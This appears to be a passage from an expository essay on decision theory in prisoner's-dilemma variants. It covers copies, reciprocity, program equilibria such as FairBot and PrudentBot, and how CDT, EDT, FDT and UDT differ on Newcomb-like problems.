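You can see the mistake by changing how much the chooser gives up. Suppose you value the other copy's units exactly as much as your own, a fair coin picks the chooser, and growing makes the chooser lose 8 units so that the other gains 5. A rule of growing then leaves you worse off by 3 whoever is picked. If you are the chooser, you lose 8 and value the other's gain at 5. If the other copy is the chooser, you gain 5 and value its loss at 8. If you credited growing with 5 units for kindness and 5 more for policy, you would wrongly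 favor it, because 10 is more than 8.

The two reasons can still reinforce each other if you do the full calculation. In the original one-sided game with copies, when you give a weight *K* to the other's units, growing is better in advance when

*p*(5*K* − 1) + (1 − *p*)(5 − *K*) > 0.

With no kindness, growing is better as long as *p* is below 5/6, or about 0.83. If *K* is 0.1, growing is better as long as *p* is below about 0.91. When *p* is 0.9, uncertainty about being the chooser isn't enough on its own to favor growing, and neither is a *K* of 0.1, which is too small to make a known chooser grow. Together they are enough, and combining them doesn't count anything twice. With a fair coin, a positive *K* doesn't change which rule is better, because the rule treats both copies alike.

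Your choice should depend on what you value now, whatever the origin of those values. Someone might object that we are only kind because kindness paid off for our ancestors, perhaps through correlation or reciprocation, so our values already include the decision theory. But a parent's love for a child also has an evolutionary explanation, and we don't usually think parents should discount it for that reason. The objection has more force if you made yourself care about the other player *because* caring was a good policy, as MacIntosh recommended. Your new preferences already lead you to act as the policy would, so you shouldn't add the policy's benefits on top of them.

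Christiano found another kind of double counting in EDT itself. Suppose you think a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false, and a calculator that is right 99 percent of the time reports that it is true. You are then offered a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99 percent confidence you would expect to lose about $9, so you should refuse.

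But suppose there are many copies of you, each with its own calculator, and you care about their total winnings. You reason that if the statement is true, 99 percent of the copies have seen what you saw and will bet as you do, and if it is false, only 1 percent have. For each copy in existence, you expect to win 0.99 × 0.99 × $1 and to lose 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000, for a net gain of about $0.88, so you accept a terrible bet. You have counted the calculator's report twice, once in your confidence in the statement and again in the number of copies who are betting.

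Christiano proposes to fix this by having evidential reasoners calculate without updating first. If you keep the original probability of one half, you expect to win 0.5 × 0.99 × $1 and lose 0.5 × 0.01 × $1,000 per copy, a net loss of about $4.50, so you refuse, as you should. Not updating seems the natural way to use EDT if you care about all the copies equally, and someone who does this will also grow in the one-sided game with a fair coin.

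*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that evidential reasoners may update anyway. It denies that double counting is a decisive objection, or that diachronic Dutch books are (series of bets, accepted over time, that are certain to lose money overall). A reasoner who updates can say that she is now 99 percent confident, and that the bet looks terrible only from the standpoint of someone who hasn't seen the calculator. The chooser who takes the larger share after the coin toss could defend herself in much the same way.

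Christiano suspected that, for selfish players, being updateless is really a matter of what you value. He imagined that you split into two copies, A and B, and that A can press a button to lose $1 and give B $2. Before either copy knows which it is, both want A to press. Once A sees the letter A, its choice depends only on whether it cares about a copy that has seen something different. If he is right, then in this case and in the one-sided pie game, caring about the other copy and ignoring which copy you are would be two descriptions of one reason, so you should count it only once. But in counterfactual mugging, caring about everyone who exists gives you no reason to pay the predictor, because nobody who exists is better off if you do.

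## What if the players can predict each other or read each other's programs?

A player who knows you well can predict your choice even if she thinks nothing like you. If she cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate, your choice is evidence about hers. Christiano called this reciprocity and counted it as a reason to cooperate separate from kindness and similarity.

Reciprocity, *R*, is the part of *C* that arises because the other player predicts your choice and responds to the prediction. Suppose a fraction *m* of players are reciprocators, who grow if and only if they predict that you will, and the rest ignore you. If a reciprocator's prediction is right with probability *v* whichever choice you make, she grows with probability *v* when you grow and 1 − *v* when you take, so *R* is *m*(2*v* − 1). In the pie game, a selfish evidential reasoner with no other link to the other player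 should grow when *R* exceeds 1/5. If everyone reciprocates, predictions have to be right more than 60 percent of the time. If predictions are right 80 percent of the time, more than a third of players have to reciprocate. If only one player in five reciprocates, growing just breaks even with taking when predictions are perfect, and does worse otherwise.

### Prediction without similarity

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described a case of prediction without similarity. A program on a fast computer works out what a program on a slow computer will do against it, then makes the same choice. The slow program gets 9 by growing and 5 by taking, even if the two programs have nothing in common, so in effect it faces Newcomb's problem. Perfect copies in separate rooms, by contrast, will choose alike even if neither tries to predict the other.

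Some readers of Christiano's wormhole game doubted that the two reasons can be separated neatly. One thought reciprocity was just one of many sources of correlation. If you are kind partly because your ancestors kept meeting kind people, your kindness is a sort of prediction about others, even though you aren't predicting anything now. Rules of thumb learned from dealing with people raise the same difficulty. Christiano replied that he should have called the other reason "similarity", and that neither reason is part of the other.

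You can often tell them apart by asking what would happen if the other player knew nothing about you. A copy would still match your choice, but the fast program would not. The answer is less clear for rules of thumb, so the commenter has a point. The distinction hardly matters for a single decision, because an evidential reasoner compares the whole of *C* with 1/5, wherever *C* comes from. But it does matter if you want to strengthen the link, because you can increase *R* by making yourself easier to read, without becoming more similar to the other player.

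Another commenter thought Christiano underestimated people, and said he could predict quite well which of his friends would cooperate in such situations, partly because he could ask them how they reason. But accurate predictions do not guarantee a high *R*. If a friend expects you to grow because you always have, she will expect it today even if you are about to take. She may be right 99 times in 100 and still give you no evidential reason to grow, because her prediction rests on your record, which you already know. This is why the formula requires her to be right whichever choice you make. Christiano expected *R* to be far below 1 for people who reason evidentially, because so much besides today's decision affects what others expect of them.

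Under causal decision theory (CDT), a prediction that someone has already made gives you no reason to cooperate, because your choice can't change it. An exception is when the other player predicts you by running a detailed simulation. You might then be the simulation, in which case your choice affects what the other player does.

### A program that cooperates with copies of itself

Computer programs can read each other much better than people can. In Howard's imaginary tournament, each program receives the other's code before it chooses. If each program runs the other to see what it does, neither ever finishes. Howard's solution was a program that compares the two texts. It grows if they are identical and takes otherwise. R. Preston McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

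A program can recognize its own text without containing an endless series of copies of itself. Howard wrote the instructions twice, first as instructions and then in quotation marks. The program checks that the other program's text consists of the quoted passage without its quotation marks, followed by the same passage with them. His BASIC version has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that repeat them as data, and a final "END" line.

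Suppose you know that the other group will submit this copy-checker. If you submit it too, you both get 9. If you submit anything else, the other program takes, and you get 5 at most. Neither group can gain by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied the same program in 2004, called this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of acts. Dominance no longer favors taking, because the other program reads yours and responds to it, so even a selfish causal reasoner would submit the copy-checker here. But two programs that always take are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

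The copy-checker can also do well in a mixed population. If five copy-checkers and five programs that always take all play one another once, each copy-checker gets 61 units and each taker gets 45. The copy-checker resembles a gene that biologists have imagined, which gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to help others with green beards. A mutant could keep the beard and stop helping, but a taker cannot fake the signal that Howard's program looks for, because that signal is the program's own code.

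This program's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If one group adds a space to its copy, the texts no longer match and both programs take. Howard foresaw populations splitting into types that cooperate internally but not with each other, "although the differences between types are minute", and remarked that this also happens in the real world. He suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma, but an extra space would also stop two subroutines from matching.

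Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate the problem with two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other works on global warming gets 50,000. If open-source AI systems managed the funds, they could in principle secure the 40,000 each by checking that their code was identical. But each system would probably contain code specific to its own fund's causes, so the check would fail.

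### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more tolerant program, FairBot, bases its move on what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. It searches for a proof that the other program will grow against it, and grows if it finds one and takes otherwise. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had FairBot search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never grows while the other program takes. Barasz and colleagues call such a program *unexploitable*.

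Two FairBots seem bound to get stuck, because each needs a proof that the other will grow, and the other will grow only if it finds a proof about the first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them gave either the wrong answer or a bad argument for the right one.

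Both FairBots grow, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose the axioms prove that *if* a statement *p* is provable, then *p* is true. By Löb's theorem, they also prove *p* itself. The argument for the FairBots has five steps.

1. Let *p* be the statement that FairBot grows against FairBot.
2. If *p* has a proof, FairBot will find it and grow, so *p* will be true.
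3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code, so the axioms can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove *p*.
5. Both FairBots find a proof of *p*, and both grow.

Löb's theorem avoids the regress with a single statement that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a statement *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *p*". Suppose *L* is provable. The axioms can then also prove that *L* is provable, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of *p*. We already know that *p* is true if it is provable. So if *L* is provable, then *p* is true. This is equivalent to *L*, so we have proved *L*, and *p* follows.

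FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, since the argument depends only on what the programs do. But a small change in what the programs search for can end this cooperation. A program that grows unless it finds a proof that the other will take looks more trusting than FairBot, yet two such programs take from each other. If there were a proof that they take, they would find it and take, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

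*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when this trusting program meets FairBot. Swapping "grow" and "take" throughout FairBot's code gives you the trusting program, so the two must make opposite choices. FairBot never grows while the other takes, so FairBot takes and the trusting program grows. This result settles a problem from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), which stressed how hard it is to guess the outcome of even a single game of this sort.

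### Programs with limited time

The original FairBot could not run on a real computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch gave it a limit of *k* characters per proof. This might have ruined the argument, since Löb's theorem uses proofs about other proofs, and these could be too long to fit. Critch therefore proved a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length. If the logical system has a compact notation for numbers and an efficient way to check proofs, the proof that both FairBots choose to grow gets longer only about as fast as the number of digits in *k*. For every *k* above some threshold, this proof fits within the limit, and both programs find it. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, both programs take.

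Critch's result also covers programs with different code and different limits, provided that the limits are large enough and that each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues have since used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that two limited FairBots cooperate. Critch had assumed that the logical system was efficient enough, but they proved it for theirs. However, their argument does not show how large the limits must be, and searching through all proofs up to a given length is impractical.

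Running another program is usually easier than proving something about it, particularly if the program is a large neural network. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) describes a program that can run its opponent without causing an endless chain of simulations. With a small probability *ε*, it grows. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program grows without running a simulation, and all the earlier ones copy it. If *ε* is 1 percent, the chain is about 100 programs long on average. In the pie game, a program that always takes gets 5 + 5*ε* against this one, which is less than 9 as long as *ε* is below 4/5.

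Oesterheld proved that this simulating program and FairBot also cooperate with each other, so the two groups do not have to agree on a method. Neither program can cooperate with a copy-checker.

Simulation is harder with three groups because each program runs two others, each of those runs two more, and the number of simulations doubles at each level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers. These numbers set how many levels of simulation there will be in advance, and every program runs the others with fewer levels left. These programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player does better than the worst that the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, simulating programs cannot reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz showed to be possible with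 copy-checking.

### Why a selfish player takes from an unconditional grower

The table shows what three programs get in the pie game, assuming that FairBot's limit is large enough.

| Your program | Against one that always grows | Against one that always takes | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always grows** | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| **Always takes** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **FairBot** | 9 | 5 | 9 |

FairBot does at least as well as the unconditional grower against every opponent here. Compared with a program that always takes, it gains 4 units when it meets another FairBot and loses 1 when it meets an unconditional grower. FairBot is therefore a better choice than always taking unless unconditional growers outnumber FairBots by more than four to one.

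FairBot gains nothing by giving up that unit, because an unconditional grower, like the driver who gives lifts to everyone, doesn't respond to what kind of player you are. *C* and *R* are therefore both zero, and a selfish player should take.

Barasz and colleagues defend this conclusion with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out, where you would infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in the hospital, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, you are in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that cooperates unconditionally, yet nobody thinks you should repay it by infecting your friends. Most people would feel differently about a generous person, but they probably care about that person, so they would be cooperating out of kindness rather than reciprocity.

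Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which grows only if it can prove that the other program would grow against it and would take against a program that always takes. PrudentBot gets 10 against a program that always grows, and still gets 9 against FairBot or another PrudentBot. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators make much the same distinction. Limiting the length of PrudentBot's proofs is harder, because it has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof would fail. Duclaux and colleagues found that when the two programs have the same limit, whether they cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about the length of such proofs.

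No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes any given feature. For example, an opponent could refuse to grow for programs that take.

Unconditional growers can still survive if other programs make taking unprofitable. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds spread. Every population in their main simulations ended in full cooperation, usually with a mix of FairBots and unconditional growers. In a population of unconditional growers alone, programs that always take would get more than anyone else and spread. In the pie game, a mix of unconditional growers and FairBots can resist them if more than one in five is a FairBot.

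### Why people rarely meet the conditions

None of this works unless the other player accurately reads the program that will actually make your choice and acts on what it reads. If you could secretly replace a program that grows with one that takes, you would gain a unit, and so would the other player by doing the same. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always make such substitutions, the program equilibria have the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game, which in the pie game means that both players take.

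They also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. In one set of simulations, programs grew only if they were at least 80 percent confident that the other program was one they would grow with. When the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about which program they faced, every equilibrium was mutual taking. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold depends on the programs and how cautious they are, but a small loss of transparency can evidently eliminate cooperation altogether.

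Language models can already read simple programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. If a reciprocator could predict you with 88 percent accuracy whichever choice you made, *R* would be 0.76, far above the threshold. But these programs were short and written in a language designed to be readable.

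People have no source code to exchange. They can describe how they make decisions, but a taker can give the same description as a grower, and an honest person may change her mind later. Barasz and colleagues thought our ability to read each other only very slightly resembles their setup. They considered governments and corporations a somewhat closer match, but warned that applying the results to them would not be straightforward. Critch and colleagues point out that a company can read another company's bylaws. However, bylaws usually leave the important decisions to someone whose mind the other company cannot read.

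Even with perfect transparency, program equilibrium addresses which program to submit but, as Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge, sidesteps how an agent should reason once the game has begun. Critch notes that if two FairBots in separate rooms are about to display their answers at the same moment, either would seem, considered causally, to gain by displaying "take", since that could no longer affect the other. He thinks this reasoning is misplaced, because no program can take from a FairBot while the FairBot grows. If one of the programs were going to take, the other would never have found a proof that the first would grow.

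## Which decision theories fit all of these cases?

Christiano thought his variants of the prisoner's dilemma challenge simple accounts of decision theory. The table shows what three kinds of theory recommend to a selfish player in four versions of the pie game.

| The other player | CDT | EDT | Policy-based theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A perfect copy, choosing at the same time** | Take | Grow | Grow |
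| **A stranger whose choice is unrelated to yours** | Take | Take | Take |
| **A copy you have just seen grow** | Take | Take | Grow |
| **A copy that has no choice** | Take | Take | Grow if a fair coin made you the chooser; take if you were always going to be |

Every entry in the CDT column comes from the same comparison. You can't causally influence what the other player does, so you hold its behavior fixed and compare your two acts. Growing always yields 1 unit less: 4 + 5*q* against 5 + 5*q* if you don't know what the other player will do, 9 against 10 if you have seen it grow, and 7 against 8 if only you can choose.

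Under EDT, you also treat your act as evidence about the other player. Against a perfect copy, you expect 9 units if you grow and 5 if you take. But your choice is no evidence about the stranger, a move you have already seen, or a choice that nobody will make. In those rows, growing again loses you 1 unit.

Under policy-based theories, you compare rules by their average payoff, calculated before you know your position. In the simultaneous game, copies get 9 each if their rule is to grow and 5 each if it is to take. If they move in turn and a coin decides who goes first, copies who grow first average 9 if they answer growth with growth and 7 if they answer it with taking. If the coin instead decides which copy has a choice, growing averages 7 and taking averages 5. Against the stranger, your rule makes no difference to theirs, so a rule of growing loses you a unit.

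People disagree about what the table's entries should be, so the table doesn't settle which theory is right. If you are sure only that you should grow with a perfect copy, EDT is enough. If you also think you should grow after watching your copy grow, you need a theory that compares policies. Someone like Lewis, who would take even against a perfect copy, can accept CDT.

### What you hold fixed

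All these theories tell you to choose the option with the highest expected value. They differ over which of your beliefs should change when you imagine choosing differently. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, bring this out by separating the facts that your act can influence from those it can't. Let *f* be one way the facts beyond your influence might be, such as the other player growing. In the simplest case, your act *a* and the facts *f* together settle the outcome, and the value of the act is

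- under CDT, the sum over every *f* of P(*f*) × U(*a*, *f*);
- under EDT, the sum over every *f* of P(*f* | *a*) × U(*a*, *f*).

Suppose you initially think your copy is equally likely to grow or take. Under CDT, you use a probability of one half that your copy grows when you evaluate either act, so growing is worth 6.5 and taking 7.5. Under EDT, you use a probability of 1 that your copy grows when you evaluate growing and 0 when you evaluate taking, so growing is worth 9 and taking 5.

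FDT keeps the CDT formula but holds fixed only the facts that don't depend on the output of your decision procedure. A copy's choice does depend on that output, so it varies with yours, and you again compare 9 with 5. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call this link *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because both displays depend on the same sum, even though neither calculator affects the other.

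The theories can be written more generally for a player who has observed something, *o*, before choosing.

- EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E[*U* | *A* = *a*, *O* = *o*].
- CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E[*U* | do(*A* = *a*), *O* = *o*].
- FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E[*U* | do(*F*(*o*) = *a*)].
- UDT: choose the rule *π* with the highest E[*U* | *Π* = *π*].

Here E[*U* | …] is the payoff you expect given what follows the bar. The expression do(*A* = *a*), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that you set your act to *a* and recalculate only what the act causes. *F*(*o*) is your decision procedure's output on input *o*. A rule *π* lists an act for every observation you might make.

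Under EDT and CDT, you treat the observation *o* as settled, so if you have seen the copy grow, you consider only the possibilities in which it grew. Under FDT, *o* tells you which output you are choosing, but you still count the possibilities in which you would have observed something else. Under UDT, you choose the whole rule at once, using the probabilities you had before observing anything. This is why a player who follows FDT or UDT can give up a unit after the coin has landed.

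FDT and UDT are not clearly distinct. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, and MacDermott and colleagues find the two theories hard to compare because neither has a complete definition. The UDT formula above is evidential, but some versions of UDT use logical dependence instead.

FDT and EDT agree about copies but can disagree when a choice is merely correlated with an outcome. In a well-known example, a lesion makes people love smoking and also usually gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner refuses to smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. But the lesion doesn't depend on what anyone's decision procedure outputs, so under FDT, as under CDT, a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. According to the tickle defence, EDT may also recommend smoking if smokers can feel their craving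 before they decide.

### Is your copy's choice an effect of yours?

In a causal graph, points represent variables and arrows run from causes to effects. A graph of two copies of an agent has to show why their choices match even though neither choice causes the other. MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs, which give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how the first one behaves. A decision's mechanism is the rule the agent follows.

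In the graph for two copies, arrows run from their shared source code to each copy's rule, from each rule to that copy's act, and from both acts to your payoff. Whether the other copy's act counts as an effect of your choice depends on which part of the graph you imagine changing.

- You might change only your act. This cuts the arrow from your rule to your act and leaves the copy as it was, so taking is better by 1 unit.
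- You might change your rule, understood as the program physically stored in your own machine. The copy's machine stores its own program, which doesn't change, so taking is still better by 1.
- You might change what the shared code computes wherever it runs. The copy's rule is then downstream of yours, and growing is better, by 9 to 5.

Under EDT, you treat your act as something you have just learned, without intervening anywhere. You reason back from the act to your rule and the shared code, then forward to what the copy does.

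The graphs also show that choosing a policy isn't enough to make you cooperate with a copy. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of CDT, in which you choose a rule and ignore your observations, but count only the rule's physical effects. This version leaves the extra $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, because the predictor has examined the agent's rule. It still defects against a twin, because nobody has examined its rule and the rule can't physically affect the twin's program. In the pie game, it would choose to take in every row of the table. The right-hand column therefore describes only those policy-based theories that also let your copy's rule vary with yours.

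Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, argues that the graph needs an abstract variable for what the code computes, because a shared physical origin isn't enough to explain why copies match. The example is two imaginary calculators, one built by the Maya and the other in Song Dynasty China, that both multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Once you know how each machine works, an ordinary causal graph treats their outputs as independent. If you used that graph and learned that the third digit on one machine was odd, you would still assign a 50% chance to the third digit on the other being odd. But you know that the digits will match, and you can represent this by adding a variable for the product itself, with an arrow to each machine.

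This is a good reason to include logical facts in your picture of the world, but it doesn't show that you should imagine changing them. A causal theorist can draw the same graph, agree that the copies will almost certainly do the same thing, and still insist that you choose only your own act.

### Does the game reward irrationality?

Growers who meet copies of themselves get 9, while takers who do so get 5. Causal theorists usually reply that people in such comparisons are rewarded for being irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein put the reply in terms of Newcomb's problem. Among people who walk into a room where the opaque box is full, those who take both boxes do better than those who take one, and the same holds among people who walk into a room where it is empty. People who take one box get richer only because they tend to walk into better rooms.

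Some situations reward bad reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards anyone whose theory is to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would adopt that theory as a general account of rationality. They point out that Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor responds only to what you will choose, not to how you decide. You could take one box because of EDT, FDT or a superstition and still get the million. They also object that a causal theorist who calls one-boxing irrational at this stage assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

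The causal theorist's reply seems even weaker in the case of copies, because nobody hands out rewards. A grower's copy grows because both run the same program. A causal theorist can still say that a grower is lucky in her partner and would have got 10 by taking, but nobody in her situation ever gets that 10, because a perfect copy of a taker also takes.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet, devised by Arif Ahmed, that has the same feature but involves no copy or predictor. In it, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or leave it down, and the payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe made it inevitable that you would leave it down.

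| | It was inevitable that you would leave it down | It was not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| **You raise your arm** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| **You leave it down** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

CDT favors raising your arm, because you can't influence what happened yesterday and raising it is $9 better in both columns. But if you raise it, it wasn't inevitable that you would leave it down, so you lose $1, whereas you win $1 if you leave it down. You can't win the $10, just as you can't get the 10 units for taking while a perfect copy of you grows.

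Kment accepts Ahmed's verdict but doesn't conclude that EDT is right in general. He proposes that you evaluate your options with EDT on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your act, and with CDT on the assumption that they don't, then average the two results, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. Against a perfect copy, growing is 4 units better on the first calculation and 1 unit worse on the second, so you should grow if you give determinism a weight of more than one fifth. A program that knows it is deterministic would therefore grow against its copy.

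Other causal theorists think CDT can survive such cases. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, responds to a related challenge from Adam Elga. Elga proved that, under certain assumptions, you can't use CDT to bet on the laws of nature you believe in and also to take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem that depends on those laws. Fusco denies the assumption that you bring the same starting probabilities to both problems, because your beliefs about the outcome can shift while you deliberate and may shift differently in each problem.

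### Can you bind yourself in advance?

A second way to defend CDT is to concede that it leads to poor results against a copy but argue that a causal reasoner with enough foresight can prevent them. Suppose someone will copy you on Monday, and on Sunday you can sign a contract that forces you and all your future copies to grow. Signing causes both players to grow, so you will get 9 instead of 5. CDT therefore favors signing, even for a fee of almost 4 units.

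But you can't use this method with copies that already exist. Suppose the offer comes on Tuesday, and each copy can bind only itself. Your signature has no effect on the other copy, so according to CDT, signing will lose you a unit. The other copy reasons the same way, you both refuse, and each of you gets 5. More generally, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal reasoner who could rewrite its own decision procedure would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for those already under way. They think the correct theory would recommend its own continued use. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational person's plans can be inconsistent over time in this way.

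Soares and Fallenstein concede that CDT gives the right answer in one case. A programmer who could alter just one of the copies, after the copying but before the game, should make it take the larger share, since the other copy would stay as it was. But the altered program is no longer a perfect copy, and a program deciding by its ordinary reasoning can't make itself an exception in the same way.

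Binding commitments also help to separate copies and predictors from mere correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal reasoner two contracts, well before she faces either problem. She would bind herself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it, but she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because this wouldn't protect her from the lesion. So even a causal reasoner has a reason to treat the two problems differently.

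### What if you don't know which copy you are?

A causal reasoner may also cooperate if she is unsure which copy she is. Suppose both copies want copy A to be rich, and she doesn't know whether she is A or B. If she is A, growing makes A lose 1 unit. If she is B, growing gives A 5 units. At even odds, growing causes A to gain 2 units on average, and it is the better choice whenever she has more than a one-in-six chance of being B.

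The same reasoning can lead a causal reasoner to take one box in Newcomb's problem if she might be the predictor's simulation, but only if the simulation cares how much money the original gets.

In the pie game between selfish copies, each wants the units that arrive in its own room. Whichever copy you are, growing loses you 1 unit and gives 5 to someone you don't care about, so uncertainty about which copy you are makes no difference. You might also know which copy you are. If one copy wears a blue hat and the other a red one, each can tell which it is, but they will probably still make the same choice.

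### Is EDT managing the news?

Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He meant that people who follow EDT choose acts because they are signs of good outcomes, even when the acts don't cause those outcomes. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him but don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, because FDT also recommends taking one box and doesn't treat the choice as news, so they offer another case.

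Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a light in each of two rounds. Each light is red or green, with a 90 percent chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10 percent chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds. He is certain that he responds to every red light in the same way, and he has just seen one.

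If John refuses to pay, he should think he has a 90 percent chance of being tortured. If he pays, he may already have paid in the first round and now be in the second. In that case he may have rigged the red light himself, so the light is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate the exact probability for a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, which avoids some disputes about how to reason when you don't know what time it is. In this version, paying lowers the probability of torture to about 87 percent. John will pay $2 at most, so EDT favors paying as long as torture is worse for him than losing about $60.

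Paying is foolish because the coin has already landed and the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as refusers. Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his money. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because the evidence comes from what John does and not from an inclination he could notice beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein add that the case works just as well with twins who will certainly make the same choice, so nobody has to lose any memories.

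Soares and Fallenstein describe a more expensive example. An AI system that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts how the system would respond to a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The letter explains how the researcher decided whether to send it.

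Once the system has the letter, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. EDT therefore favors paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But a system that pays gets the letter 99.6 percent of the time and loses about $100.2 million on average. A system that refuses gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average. As with John's payment, paying doesn't make the bad event less likely.

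These cases don't undermine the evidential argument for growing with a copy, because copies that grow do end up with more than copies that take. They also don't count against every evidential theory. An updateless evidential reasoner compares rules before the letter arrives, sees that the risk of a scandal is 0.4 percent under either rule, and refuses to pay. Likewise, before John sees any light, his risk of torture is one half whether or not his rule is to pay, so he should keep his dollar.

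EDT also has trouble evaluating an act you are certain you won't choose. To evaluate growing, you need the probability of each outcome given that you grow. If you are certain you will take, that probability is normally undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, a reasoner ignores any act to which she gives zero probability, so she does whichever act she starts out certain she will do, whatever the payoffs are. A program that can work out its own output in advance might have this problem.

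### What if your program had a different output?

FDT avoids these problems by having you consider what would happen if your decision procedure had a different output. For a deterministic procedure, this means supposing that a mathematical fact is false and working out which other facts would change with it. Nobody has a complete account of how to do that.

MacDermott and colleagues show how serious the gap is by asking how an agent could learn the probabilities each theory requires. For EDT, you could watch many similar agents face the same problem and record their acts and payoffs. For CDT, you could run an experiment that randomly assigns acts to agents. For FDT, you would have to observe what happens when a program computes something other than what it actually computes, which no experiment can show. They call this FDT's *epistemic problem*.

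Yudkowsky and Soares admit that finding these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but they regard it as technical rather than philosophical. They argue that people already reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, and about how their choices bear on other people's predictions, without a complete theory of how to do so. This is a fair reply for perfect copies, where it is obvious what should change together. It helps much less with two programs that are nearly the same, because even a small difference may break the logical link between them.

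An essay also called *Functional Decision Theory* raises a deeper objection, that there is no sensible answer to how other necessary mathematical facts would differ if an algorithm's output were different. It argues that CDT avoids this problem because a causal reasoner can imagine acting differently without holding fixed the initial conditions that made her actual act inevitable. But if the past would have been slightly different, it is less clear why a copy whose program comes from that past would stay exactly the same.

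In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether the two calculators compute the same function seems to depend on what the foreign calculator's users mean by a minus sign. If FDT's advice depends on which systems share your algorithm, it may also depend on such conventions.

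MacAskill also objects that FDT violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his principle that if you know exactly what each option will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you most. In his example, you can either take the left-hand box, in which you can see a bomb, or pay $100 to take the empty right-hand box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted that you would take the left-hand one. Someone who always takes the left-hand box almost always saves $100, so under FDT you should take it, even though you can see that you will burn to death.

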